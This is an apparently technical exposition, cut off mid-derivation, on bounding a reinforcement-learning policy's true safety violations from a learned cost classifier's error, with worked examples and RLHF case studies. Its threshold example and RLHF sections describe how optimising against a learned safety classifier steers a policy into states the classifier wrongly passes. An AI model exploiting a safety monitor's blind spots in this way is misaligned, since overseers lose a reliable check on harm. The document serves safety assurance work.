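# Bounding a policy's real constraint violations from the error of a learned cost classifier

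## What has to be bounded, and why accuracy alone does not bound it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent trained on reward alone may learn dangerous behaviour, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning add a constraint that the agent must avoid certain situations or enter them only rarely. Often nobody can write that constraint as a formula. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers would have to anticipate every aggressive lane change and all risky overtaking. Developers can instead ask a person or an automated checker to label examples as safe or unsafe, then use the labels to train a cost classifier, a function that predicts whether the real constraint forbids a given state or state-action pair.

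The developers then train the agent to earn reward without the classifier flagging violations. They want to know how often the trained agent violates the real constraint. This rate can be very different from the classifier's known error rate on its labelled examples, because training changes which situations the agent encounters.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early example of this problem. For about four and a half hours, a person watched agents learn Atari games and blocked every action that would end in a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person and take over the blocking. It worked in two simple cases. In Road Runner, an early version let very few deaths through at first, but much later in training it let through almost as many as an agent suffered without oversight.

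### Policies, costs and the occupancy measure

The standard model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

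To total the reward over a long run, most authors multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that each later step counts a little less. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward, and a limit on that cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) defines the feasible policies as those whose expected discounted cost is at or below the limit. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest reward.

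The true cost c(s, a) is 1 if taking action a in state s violates the real constraint and 0 otherwise. Such a cost often comes from a quantity crossing a threshold, such as a temperature exceeding its limit. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) sets the cost to 1 when a violation function h(s) is positive, though h is unavailable in most applications.

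How often a policy violates the constraint depends on where it goes. The occupancy measure ρ of a policy is the distribution of the states and actions it visits, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. There is an equivalent picture without the formula. After every step, end the run with probability 1 − γ, and write down the state and action at which it ended. Over many runs the notes follow ρ. The violation rate is then the average of the true cost over the occupancy measure:

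violation rate = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a)

The expected discounted cost, as Achiam and colleagues define it, equals this violation rate divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, limiting the discounted cost to 1 is equivalent to limiting the violation rate to 1%.

Papers differ on whether the occupancy measure includes the factor 1 − γ, and a mistake here changes the result by a factor of 100 in this example. Chirra and colleagues leave it out, so their occupancy measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, include it in the definition but omit the matching 1/(1 − γ) when they write the discounted cost as a sum over the occupancy measure. For runs of fixed length, many authors weight all steps equally instead of discounting, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*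 (2010) does. That paper also identifies what distinguishes this problem from ordinary supervised learning, which is that the distribution of inputs depends on the policy being chosen.

Any bound has to distinguish two policies. The reference policy generated the data that was labelled for the classifier. The new policy results from optimising reward subject to a constraint on the classifier's predictions. Each policy has its own occupancy measure and violation rate, and the bound must apply to the new policy's violation rate.

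### The violation-rate identity

Write ĉ(s, a) for the classifier's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. At every state and action

c = ĉ + c(1 − ĉ) − ĉ(1 − c)

as one can check by multiplying out the right-hand side. The product c(1 − ĉ) equals 1 only where the state and action are unsafe and the classifier lets them pass: a missed violation. The product ĉ(1 − c) equals 1 only where the classifier flags something safe: a false alarm. Averaging every term over the new policy's occupancy measure gives

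violation rate = flagged rate + missed-violation rate − false-alarm rate

where each rate is a share of the new policy's occupancy measure. The identity is exact. It holds for good classifiers and bad ones, and for any policy, so long as all four rates belong to the same policy. Adding a flagged rate from the new policy to a missed-violation rate from the reference policy's data bounds nothing.

Of the terms on the right, the flagged rate is the easy one. Anyone who can run the new policy, or simulate it faithfully, can count how often the classifier fires, and needs no labels to do so. Training usually holds this number down anyway. The false-alarm rate enters with a minus sign, so setting it to zero can only raise the total:

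violation rate ≤ flagged rate + missed-violation rate

Only the missed-violation rate still needs an upper bound. Suppose the classifier flags 2% of the new policy's visits, three quarters of them wrongly, and misses violations on another 1%. The true violation rate is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5%, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 2 + 1 = 3%. The bound is loose but valid, since counting false alarms as violations can only overestimate the rate. If the classifier flags no visits, there are no false alarms, and the violation rate equals the missed-violation rate.

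False alarms still matter for reward, because they rule out safe behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) separates the two errors when it checks a learned hazard classifier on the policy's own steps. It describes an unsafe action classified as feasible as "the error relevant for safety", and a safe action classified as infeasible as a sign of conservatism. It counts the dangerous error as a false positive because "feasible" is its positive class, while Saunders and colleagues count the same error as a false negative. Anyone comparing published error rates therefore has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

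Chirra and colleagues prove a special case of the identity in which the missed-violation term vanishes. Their evaluator marks a whole segment of behaviour unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, so no unsafe state-action pair appears in a segment marked safe. The ideal classifier for these labels catches every unsafe pair and overestimates the cost by exactly the amount its false alarms add. They conclude that any policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. This is correct if the labelled data cover every state, as they assume. But they also justify their method of choosing what to label by observing that the policy keeps moving into states absent from earlier data, where the model is prone to err. Training therefore tends to break the assumption that the theorem depends on.

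### The threshold example

For the reference policy, accuracy does bound the missed-violation rate. Accuracy is 1 minus the sum of the missed-violation and false-alarm rates, so the missed-violation rate cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. If a classifier is 95% accurate and flags 35% of the reference policy's visits, at most 40% of those visits are unsafe, because at most 5% are violations that the classifier missed. The same reasoning fails badly for the new policy, as a one-dimensional example shows.

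Suppose the state is a machine's speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reference policy visits all speeds uniformly. Speeds above 0.60 are unsafe, but the classifier flags only speeds above 0.65. It is wrong only between 0.60 and 0.65, where the reference policy spends 5% of its visits, so it is 95% accurate. Now suppose reward increases with speed and a new policy can hold any speed. To maximize reward without being flagged, the new policy stays at 0.65 and violates the constraint at every step.

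| Policy and classifier | Violation rate | Flagged rate | Missed-violation rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, classifier's limit at 0.65 | 40% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| New policy, classifier's limit at 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reference policy, classifier's limit at 0.55 | 40% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| New policy, classifier's limit at 0.55 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lower half of the table shows a classifier that errs on the cautious side. It is also 95% accurate, but the policy trained against it never violates the constraint. The same accuracy can therefore lead to no violations or to violations at every step. Raising the accuracy does not help by itself. A classifier that puts the limit at 0.601 is right on 99.9% of the reference policy's visits, yet the new policy stays at 0.601 and still violates at every step. The violations are smaller, but the cost is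 binary, so their size does not affect it.

Optimising a policy for reward systematically steers it toward high-reward states that the classifier wrongly labels as safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in world models, which are learned models that predict the effects of an agent's actions. Optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, which is one of the reasons the paper gives for holding that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

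### Where the reference policy never goes

In the threshold example, the reference policy at least visited the dangerous strip. Without such visits, even perfect accuracy on the data does not bound real violations. If the reference policy keeps its speed below 0.5, every label is "safe". A classifier that passes everything is then 100% accurate on the data, but a policy trained against it runs the machine at full speed. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* addresses this problem for datasets with no unsafe samples, and has to add a description of the constraint from outside the data.

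Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even someone with perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if further assumptions determine a single labelling rule there. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, consider a new distribution that leaves the support of the old one, roughly the region that the old distribution visits with positive probability. The old distribution does not determine the labels outside its support, so their average over the new distribution can take any value, and no amount of old data can estimate it. The requirement is stricter with finite data and no assumption about the shape of the labelling rule. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric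 Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) points out that old samples then help at a new point only if some of them lie close to it.

A guarantee therefore needs something besides accuracy: overlap between the two policies, structure in the constraint, or new labels.

Overlap means that the new policy visits no region vastly more often than the reference policy did. If it visited no speed more than twice as often, the faulty 5% strip could account for at most 10% of its visits. Transfer inequalities generalise this arithmetic. The policy at 0.65 has no overlap because it spends all its time at a single speed, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

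Structure means knowing something about the form of the true rule. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, assume that the rule belongs to a known class of functions. A state is then certainly safe if every function in the class that fits the labels classifies it as safe, which is the idea behind confidence sets. In the speed example, suppose the true rule is known to be a single upper limit, and the labels include a safe one at 0.58 and an unsafe one at 0.63. All speeds up to 0.58 are then safe, all from 0.63 upwards are unsafe, and those in between are undecided. Bennett and colleagues illustrate nearly the same case and compare it with one in which the labels are noisy numbers on a straight line. The undecided gap is far smaller there, because a line through the numbers shows roughly where safety ends, while yes-or-no labels give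 no such trend. These conclusions depend on the assumed class containing the true rule, which the labels alone cannot prove.

New labels are the most direct remedy. One correct label at 0.65 exposes the policy that sits there.

### Covariate shift and a change in the rule

Everything so far concerns a change in which states the agent visits. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the concept to Shimodaira (2000). Garg and colleagues include overlap in their definition, requiring the new inputs to lie within the support of the old ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes overlap a separate assumption, "sufficient support", without which it may be impossible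 to estimate the error on the new inputs consistently. Stating it separately is clearer, because a fixed labelling rule does not guarantee much. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) retells an example by Ben-David and co-authors in which the rule stays fixed and the old and new distributions are close by a standard measure, but the best classifier for the old distribution fails completely on the new one.

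Training a new policy in an unchanged environment produces only a covariate shift, provided that the state and action contain everything that determines safety. This condition should be checked in each application. Suppose the safe speed depends on the load, but the recorded state omits the load. If a new policy carries heavier loads, the same recorded state and action can go from safe to unsafe, as if the safety rule had changed. The rule itself can also change, when labellers tighten their standards or the machine wears out. Chen and Xia call this by its established name, concept shift.

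A covariate shift and a change in the labelling rule need different remedies. Under a covariate shift, if the old data cover the states that the new policy visits, one can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the states it visits more often. If the true limit has dropped from 0.60 to 0.50, the old labels at 0.55 are wrong, and reweighting them still measures the classifier's error against the old limit. Unlabelled data from the new policy cannot establish which kind of change has occurred. Garg and colleagues construct two situations with the same old labelled data and the same new inputs. The labelling rule stays fixed in one and changes in the other, and the classifier's error differs between them.

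### From steps to episodes

A violation rate counts steps, but the people responsible for a system usually think in episodes, or complete runs. In a car journey, for example, one collision is enough to spoil the whole run. A limit on expected cost does not directly limit how many episodes contain a violation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint limits the expected cost accumulated in a run and does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) notes that such a constraint can even allow violations in every run, as long as their total stays small enough.

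The union bound converts a per-step violation rate into a limit on the share of episodes that contain a violation. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If every episode has 200 steps and 0.1% of all steps violate the constraint, the sum is 200 × 0.1% = 20%, so up to 20% of episodes may contain a violation. The bound is exact when no episode contains more than one violation. If steps are independent, the figure is about 18%. If every step of a bad episode is a violation, only 0.1% of episodes are bad. These cases cannot be told apart from the per-step rate alone, so 20% is the cautious figure to use.

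Chen and colleagues use the conversion in the other direction. If the average probability of safety per step is at least 1 − δ/n, a whole episode of n steps is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. By this guarantee, keeping unsafe episodes below 1% over 200 steps requires a per-step violation rate below 0.005%, which is very hard to establish with any bound that starts from a classifier's error.

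Discounting loosens the bound on the share of bad episodes. The occupancy measure gives late steps little weight, so violations near the end of an episode barely raise the violation rate. For episodes of n steps, the bound becomes the violation rate divided by the weight of the last step, (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 and n = 200, that weight is about 0.00135, compared with 0.005 when all steps count equally. A discounted violation rate of 0.1% is then compatible with violations in about 74% of episodes. For a per-episode figure, it is better to weight all steps equally when computing the violation rate.

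The confidence level attached to a bound is separate from the probability of a violation. The high-probability guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the probability, over the randomness of learning, that all the selected policies satisfy the limit on expected cost. A bound that holds with 95% confidence may still allow a violation in one episode out of five.

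## Measuring the classifier error that enters the bound

The bound requires an upper limit on the missed-violation rate, which is the share of all visits that are unsafe but that the classifier marks as safe. At first, labels normally exist only for the reference policy's visits, so the practical task is to estimate the rate on those visits.

Published evaluations often report overall accuracy or the miss rate instead. The miss rate is the share of unsafe visits that the classifier labels safe, and multiplying it by the violation rate gives the missed-violation rate. The table shows four possible results from 10,000 labelled visits, all with 99% accuracy.

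| Unsafe visits | Missed violations | False alarms | Miss rate among unsafe states | Missed-violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 5% | 1% |

The top row comes from a classifier that never flags anything. The classifier in the bottom row catches 95% of violations but has the same missed-violation rate.

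The miss rate among unsafe states also gives a bound. If the classifier misses a share m of a policy's unsafe visits, it flags the other 1 − m, so the violation rate is at most the flagged rate divided by 1 − m. But m depends on which unsafe states the policy visits, and training changes those visits. In the speed example, m is 12.5% for the reference policy (5% of visits out of 40%) and 100% for the new one. Using the old m with the new flagged rate of zero would give an upper bound of zero, when the true violation rate is 100%. The missed-violation rate also changes with the policy, but it is a plain average over the occupancy measure, so transfer inequalities apply to it.

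One example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model that scores how harmful a response is, with positive scores meaning unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared that cost model with its own on 1,000 labelled examples, 534 of them unsafe. The Safe RLHF model missed no unsafe examples but flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The newer model missed 8 unsafe examples and flagged 22 safe ones. The Safe RLHF model therefore has the lower missed-violation rate, even though its accuracy is 57.8% and the newer model's is 97.0%. It is less useful, however, because it rejects most harmless answers.

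These rates describe a test set in which more than half the examples are unsafe. A policy that produces harmful responses 5% of the time would have a different missed-violation rate. The classifier missed 8 of 534 unsafe examples, or 1.5%, so the rescaled missed-violation rate is 1.5% of 5%, or 0.075%. This rescaling is valid only if the unsafe test examples resemble the unsafe responses the policy produces. Measuring the error on a random sample of the reference policy's own visits avoids that assumption. For a discounted rate, the sample can come from runs stopped at random, as in the picture of the occupancy measure.

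The labels also have to be right. The crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. If labellers overlook one in ten of the violations that the classifier marks as safe, the measured missed-violation rate is a tenth below the true rate.

### How many labels a limit needs

Suppose we find no missed violations in n independent labels. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. With 1,000 labels, the limit is about 0.3%.

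When some misses do occur, the exact binomial upper limit is the miss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. Five misses in 1,000 labels give an estimate of 0.5% and an upper limit of about 1.05%. For the 8 misses that Pandit and colleagues counted, the limit is about 1.4%. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose alternative, is also valid but looser for rare events. At this sample size it adds 3.9 percentage points to the estimate, so it gives a limit of 4.4% for five misses.

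A limit of 1% on unsafe episodes of 200 steps required a per-step violation rate below 0.005%. Supporting that figure from labels alone takes about 60,000 independent labels with no missed violations. Labelling only visits that the classifier passes saves some effort, because missed violations cannot occur anywhere else. If the classifier passes 65% of visits, and 1,000 random passed visits are all safe, the upper limit on the rate of missed violations is 65% of 0.3%, or about 0.2%. The saving is small when the classifier passes nearly everything.

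Labels from one episode carry less information than the same number from separate episodes. Neighbouring steps often have nearly the same state, so the classifier tends to be right or wrong on all of them. A standard correction divides the number of labels, n, by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of labelled steps per episode and r is the correlation between misses within an episode. For example, 1,000 labels from 10 episodes of 100 steps each count as about 92 independent labels when r = 0.1, which raises the zero-miss limit from 0.3% to about 3.3%. When r = 1, they count as only 10.

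Because r is uncertain, labeling one random step per episode or treating each episode as one sample is safer. If someone labels every step of 300 episodes and finds no missed violations, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of episodes contain one. If the episodes are of equal length, the per-step missed-violation rate cannot exceed the share of episodes that contain a miss.

All these limits assume that the classifier was fixed before anyone drew the labels. A classifier that memorised its training set, flagging only the examples labelled unsafe, would miss no violations in that set but almost every violation elsewhere. A milder form of the same problem arises if developers use the labels to set the flagging threshold, decide when to stop training or choose among several classifiers. The labels used to compute a limit should therefore play no part in building the classifier.

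### Labels for whole segments

Labelling single steps is slow, so Chirra and colleagues collect labels for whole segments, where a segment is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The learner then has to infer which steps were unsafe.

The direct approach assigns each state-action pair a probability of being safe and multiplies these probabilities along the segment. In long segments, the product approaches zero and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. They prove that its training loss is an upper bound on the loss of the direct approach.

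Their proof that the learned cost over-counts works one state-action pair at a time. Let g be the number of times the pair appears in segments labelled safe, and b the number of times it appears in segments labelled unsafe. If p is the estimated probability that the pair is safe, its contribution to the loss is

−g log p − b log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = g/(g + b). The learned cost is 1 when p is below 1/2, that is, when b exceeds g. An unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so g = 0, p = 0 and the classifier flags it. A safe pair has a true cost of 0, so its learned cost cannot be too low. The learned cost is therefore never below the true cost, and the excess is the share of visits that go to safe pairs with b greater than g.

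That excess can be large. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 1%, independently of the others. A safe step lies in a safe segment only if the other k − 1 steps are all safe, which has probability 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. For segments of 70 steps or more, this probability is below one half, so with enough data the classifier flags every safe state. More data therefore do not reduce the over-count in this case, although Chirra and colleagues expect it to shrink with more data or shorter segments.

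The cut-off of 1/2 causes this failure. Researchers call learning from group labels multiple-instance learning. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) cites a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai, which reduces the problem to classification with one-sided label noise, provided the items in a group are independent. In the example, unsafe pairs have p = 0 and all safe pairs have p = 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, so any cut-off between the two values separates them. With finite data, a lower cut-off raises the risk of missing violations.

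Dependence between the steps in an episode can help. If violations cluster in a few bad episodes, most safe steps lie in safe segments. This probably explains why Chirra and colleagues could use whole episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps as segments in seven tasks. They labelled single steps in the obstacle tasks, where contact is brief, and in the driving tasks, where the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe.

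The guarantee itself depends on conditions that practice does not fully meet:

- **Correct labels.** If an evaluator overlooks a violation and the pair appears in no other segment, then g = 1 and b = 0, and the classifier passes it. Repeated visits correct occasional slips but not a type of violation that the evaluator never notices. Chirra and colleagues simulated error-free feedback from the true cost.
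- **Coverage of every state-action pair.** Their method requests labels when a run contains enough new states. It ignores new actions in familiar states, because counting those made performance worse. A dangerous action in a familiar state can therefore go unlabelled, although the theorem requires data on it.
- **A separate estimate for every pair.** The proof uses exact counts, but in continuous environments a neural network has to generalise between nearby states. Chirra and colleagues found that its accuracy at predicting the segment labels was lower on new kinds of runs.

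The experiments are consistent with a small remaining error. Under a limit of zero violations, the average violation rate was 1.9% in the Point Circle task and 0.54% in Car Circle. Classifier error does not account for all of these violations, since the best runs of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost still had rates of 0.4% and 0.84%.

Training tends to correct misses sooner than false alarms. Chirra and colleagues note that a policy visits dangerous states that the classifier marks as safe, and so collects labels there, but avoids safe states that the classifier marks as dangerous. After the final round of labelling, however, nothing corrects the remaining misses.

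In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) fit the segment labels directly. Their model predicts the chance that a run is still acceptable and lowers it by a factor at each step. They describe these factors as surrogates for control that need not recover the hidden cost. A step in a bad run can leave the predicted chance almost unchanged if similar steps are common in acceptable runs. The error to measure for such a model is the share of whole runs that it accepts but the evaluator rejects.

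Fresh segment labels can still put an upper bound on the per-step missed-violation rate of an ordinary cost classifier. Every step in a safe segment is safe, so missed violations can only be steps in unsafe segments that the classifier marks as safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ten-step segments are unsafe and the classifier marks 7 steps as safe in each unsafe segment. At most 140 of the 10,000 steps, or 1.4%, are missed violations. A confidence limit for this share should treat each segment as one unit, or each episode if several segments come from the same one.

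### What High-Confidence Safe RLHF certifies

Some methods offer a guarantee that holds with a stated probability but covers only the learned cost. One example is High-Confidence Safe RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025). A language model fits the framework of policies and costs if each episode has one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action.

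Their method follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and co-authors introduced in 2019. The user defines a quantity g that should be at or below zero and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm must return a solution with g ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, and it may answer "No Solution Found". It proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the prompts into one set for training and another for the safety test.
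2. It trains a candidate model for helpfulness under a pessimistic constraint. The average learned cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay at or below a threshold τ. The margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the test and allows for the many comparisons made during training.
3. It scores the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts with the cost model and computes an upper confidence limit on the mean score, using Student's t-distribution. It returns the candidate only if that limit is low enough.

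The algorithm fails only if it returns a model whose expected cost is above the threshold. It returns a model only when the computed limit is at or below the threshold, so in a failure the limit is below the true mean. For a limit with confidence 1 − δ, this happens with probability at most δ. The proof requires independent prompts from the distribution the deployed model will face and an approximately normal sample mean. If the scores are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normal assumption. The printed algorithm compares the raw cost with zero, which matches the definition of g only when τ = 0.

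Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures in 30 trials with a small model, a data size of 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The exact version of the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the 10% that δ permits. The trials resampled the same data, so they are not fully independent and the real limit is higher. A second experiment used 72,000 training samples and 4,000 safety-test samples, with one trial at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12. High-Confidence Safe RLHF met all five thresholds, while ordinary Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

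In both experiments, "safe" means that g is at or below zero, and the definition of g is

g = (expected learned cost of the model's responses) − τ

No human safety label appears in it. If the cost model gives a harmful response a low score, that response helps the candidate pass.

The certified quantity is the average score, not the fraction of responses flagged as harmful. If 40% of responses score +2 and 60% score −3, the mean is −1 and the model passes at τ = 0, even though the cost model classifies 40% of the responses as harmful.

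The zero point is also arbitrary in Chittepu and colleagues' cost model, because they train it only on comparisons of which of two responses is more harmful. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so subtracting 5 from every score leaves the loss unchanged but can turn a failing model into a passing one. Dai and colleagues avoid this by adding a term that pushes the scores of responses labelled harmful above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Pandit and colleagues calculate that, even with this term, comparisons among as few as five responses can push a safe response's score above zero, which is an error on the cautious side.

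Chittepu and colleagues also report evidence that does not depend on their cost model. On 100 test prompts, a GPT-4 judge rated their method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This supports a relative improvement but does not give a violation rate. Dai and colleagues measured the violation rate directly for their own method. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training.

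### From the learned cost to the true violation rate

To bound true violations, the safety test should count flagged responses instead of averaging scores, then add an upper limit on the missed-violation rate to the upper limit on the flagged rate. The two limits must both hold, so each needs a higher confidence level than the combined bound. Two limits at 97.5% hold together with at least 95% confidence. If a sample of n responses contains no missed violations, the 97.5% upper limit on the missed-violation rate is about 3.7/n.

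Suppose the cost model flags 40 of 4,000 responses from the candidate, which gives an upper limit of about 1.4% on the flagged rate. Human labellers then check a separate random sample of 1,000 responses and find no missed violations, which gives an upper limit of about 0.37% on the rate of missed violations. The true violation rate is at most about 1.7% with 95% confidence.

Later methods also leave out the classifier error term. Pandit and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large fixed penalty keeps the expected learned cost within a chosen distance of its limit, so their guarantee covers the optimisation but not the classifier's error. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the expected learned cost of a model whose weights stay fixed.

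Pandit and colleagues' data show how large the omitted term can be. Their classifier passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the model trained against it, and human experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. The missed-violation rate across all 1,000 responses was therefore 5.6%, with an upper limit of about 7%, compared with 0.8% in the earlier test of 1,000 labelled examples. Optimisation against the classifier may not have caused the increase, because the prompts were different and the classifier in the earlier test had different training data. The rate was also even higher (7.2%) for responses from a Safe RLHF model that was not trained against this classifier.

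## Carrying the error to the new policy's states

Labels from the reference policy's visits give an upper limit on its missed-violation rate, ε. The bound on real violations needs the new policy's missed-violation rate, ε′, which nobody has measured yet. A transfer inequality limits ε′ in terms of ε and a distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. Several distance measures are available, and they can give very different limits for the same pair of policies.

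Write ρ₀ for the reference policy's occupancy measure and ρ₁ for the new policy's. Let M be the set of state-action pairs that violate the real constraint but that the classifier passes. Then

ε = ρ₀(M) and ε′ = ρ₁(M)

As long as the classifier and the true rule stay fixed, training the policy changes only how often the agent enters M, not M itself. The density ratio w = ρ₁/ρ₀ measures that change at each state and action.

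A small example with three regions will serve for all the inequalities.

| Region | Share of reference policy's visits | Share of new policy's visits | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Uncommon | 9% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Rare | 1% | 10% | 10 |

Suppose the density ratio is constant within each region and ε is 0.5%. If all the missed violations lie in the common region, the new policy commits them 0.56 times as often, so ε′ is 0.28%. If they all lie in the uncommon region, ε′ is 2.2%, and if they all lie in the rare region, it is 5%. Because ε is the same in all three cases, any valid bound computed from ε and the table alone must be at least 5%.

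### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set A:

TV = max |ρ₁(A) − ρ₀(A)| = ½ Σ |ρ₁ − ρ₀|

Since M is one of these sets, it follows at once that

ε′ ≤ ε + TV

In the example, the new policy moves 40% of its visits out of the common region, so TV = 0.40 and the bound is 40.5%.

Total variation (TV) is never infinite, but the bound is seldom useful because it assumes that every visit that moved landed on a missed violation. Improving the classifier also cannot bring the bound below the TV. TV is the largest change in probability over all sets of state-action pairs, and the flagged pairs are one such set, so TV is at least the change in the flagged rate. If training cuts the flagged rate from 10% to 1%, the bound is at least 9%. Discrepancy measures can be much smaller because they take the maximum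 only over sets that a given class of classifiers could get wrong.

### The maximum density ratio

Let C be the largest value of w. Then

ε′ = Σ w ρ₀ ≤ C Σ ρ₀ = Cε

where both sums run over M. With C = 10, the example gives 5%.

This is exactly the rate when all the missed violations lie in the rare region, which can happen because the region holds 1% of the reference policy's visits and ε is only 0.5%. The ratio bound therefore cannot be improved here without some information about where the errors are.

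The bound Cε can be loose when ε is larger than the region with the highest ratio. Suppose ε is 2%. The rare region can hold only half of the errors, which account for 10% of the new policy's visits. At worst, the other half lie in the uncommon region and add another 4.4%. The worst case is therefore 14.4%, while Cε is 20%.

This inequality requires a known upper bound on w at every pair that the classifier passes. Flagged pairs do not matter because M contains none of them. If the new policy visits even one passed pair that the reference policy never visits, C is infinite.

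### Chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in the ratio instead of taking its maximum:

χ² = Σ ρ₀ (w − 1)² = Σ ρ₁²/ρ₀ − 1

It is the variance of w over the reference policy's visits. For the proof, let m be 1 on M and 0 elsewhere. The average of w − 1 over ρ₀ is zero, so subtracting the constant ε from m changes nothing:

ε′ − ε = Σ ρ₀ (w − 1) m = Σ ρ₀ (w − 1)(m − ε)

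By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is √χ², and that of m is √(ε(1 − ε)). Hence

ε′ ≤ ε + √(ε(1 − ε)χ²)

In the example, χ² is about 2.06 and the bound is 10.6%, twice the ratio bound, because the same χ² allows much higher ratios. A policy that entered M 21 times as often as the reference policy, and everything else about a tenth less often, would have the same χ² and a missed-violation rate of 10.6%. No tighter bound is therefore possible from ε and χ² alone.

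Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, a paper they first presented in 2009, prove a family of inequalities that connects these two bounds. For any α above 1,

ε′ ≤ (Σ ρ₁^α ρ₀^(1−α))^(1/α) · ε^((α−1)/α)

The proof applies Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. Setting α = 2 gives a slightly weaker form of the chi-squared bound, 12.4% in the example. Setting α = 4 gives 6.4%, and the bound approaches Cε as α grows. A high α gives more weight to the largest ratios, which tightens the bound when they are moderate but loosens it when a few are enormous. Mansour and colleagues also show that this family of bounds is nearly tight. For any classifier and reference distribution, they construct a new distribution concentrated on the classifier's errors, where its error rate comes close to the bound.

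### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's visits:

KL = Σ ρ₁ ln w

It is the distance that developers most often have at hand, because training methods for language models commonly penalise it. To turn it into a bound, merge all state-action pairs into two classes, M and everything else. Merging can only lower the divergence, because it discards information. The divergence between the merged distributions is the binary divergence, so

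ε′ ln(ε′/ε) + (1 − ε′) ln((1 − ε′)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL

The upper limit on ε′ is the largest value that satisfies this inequality, and a few lines of code will find it. In the example KL is 0.53 and the limit is 19.2%. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same merging step for chi-squared, which leads back to the bound above. For KL it also derives a formula that holds for every positive c:

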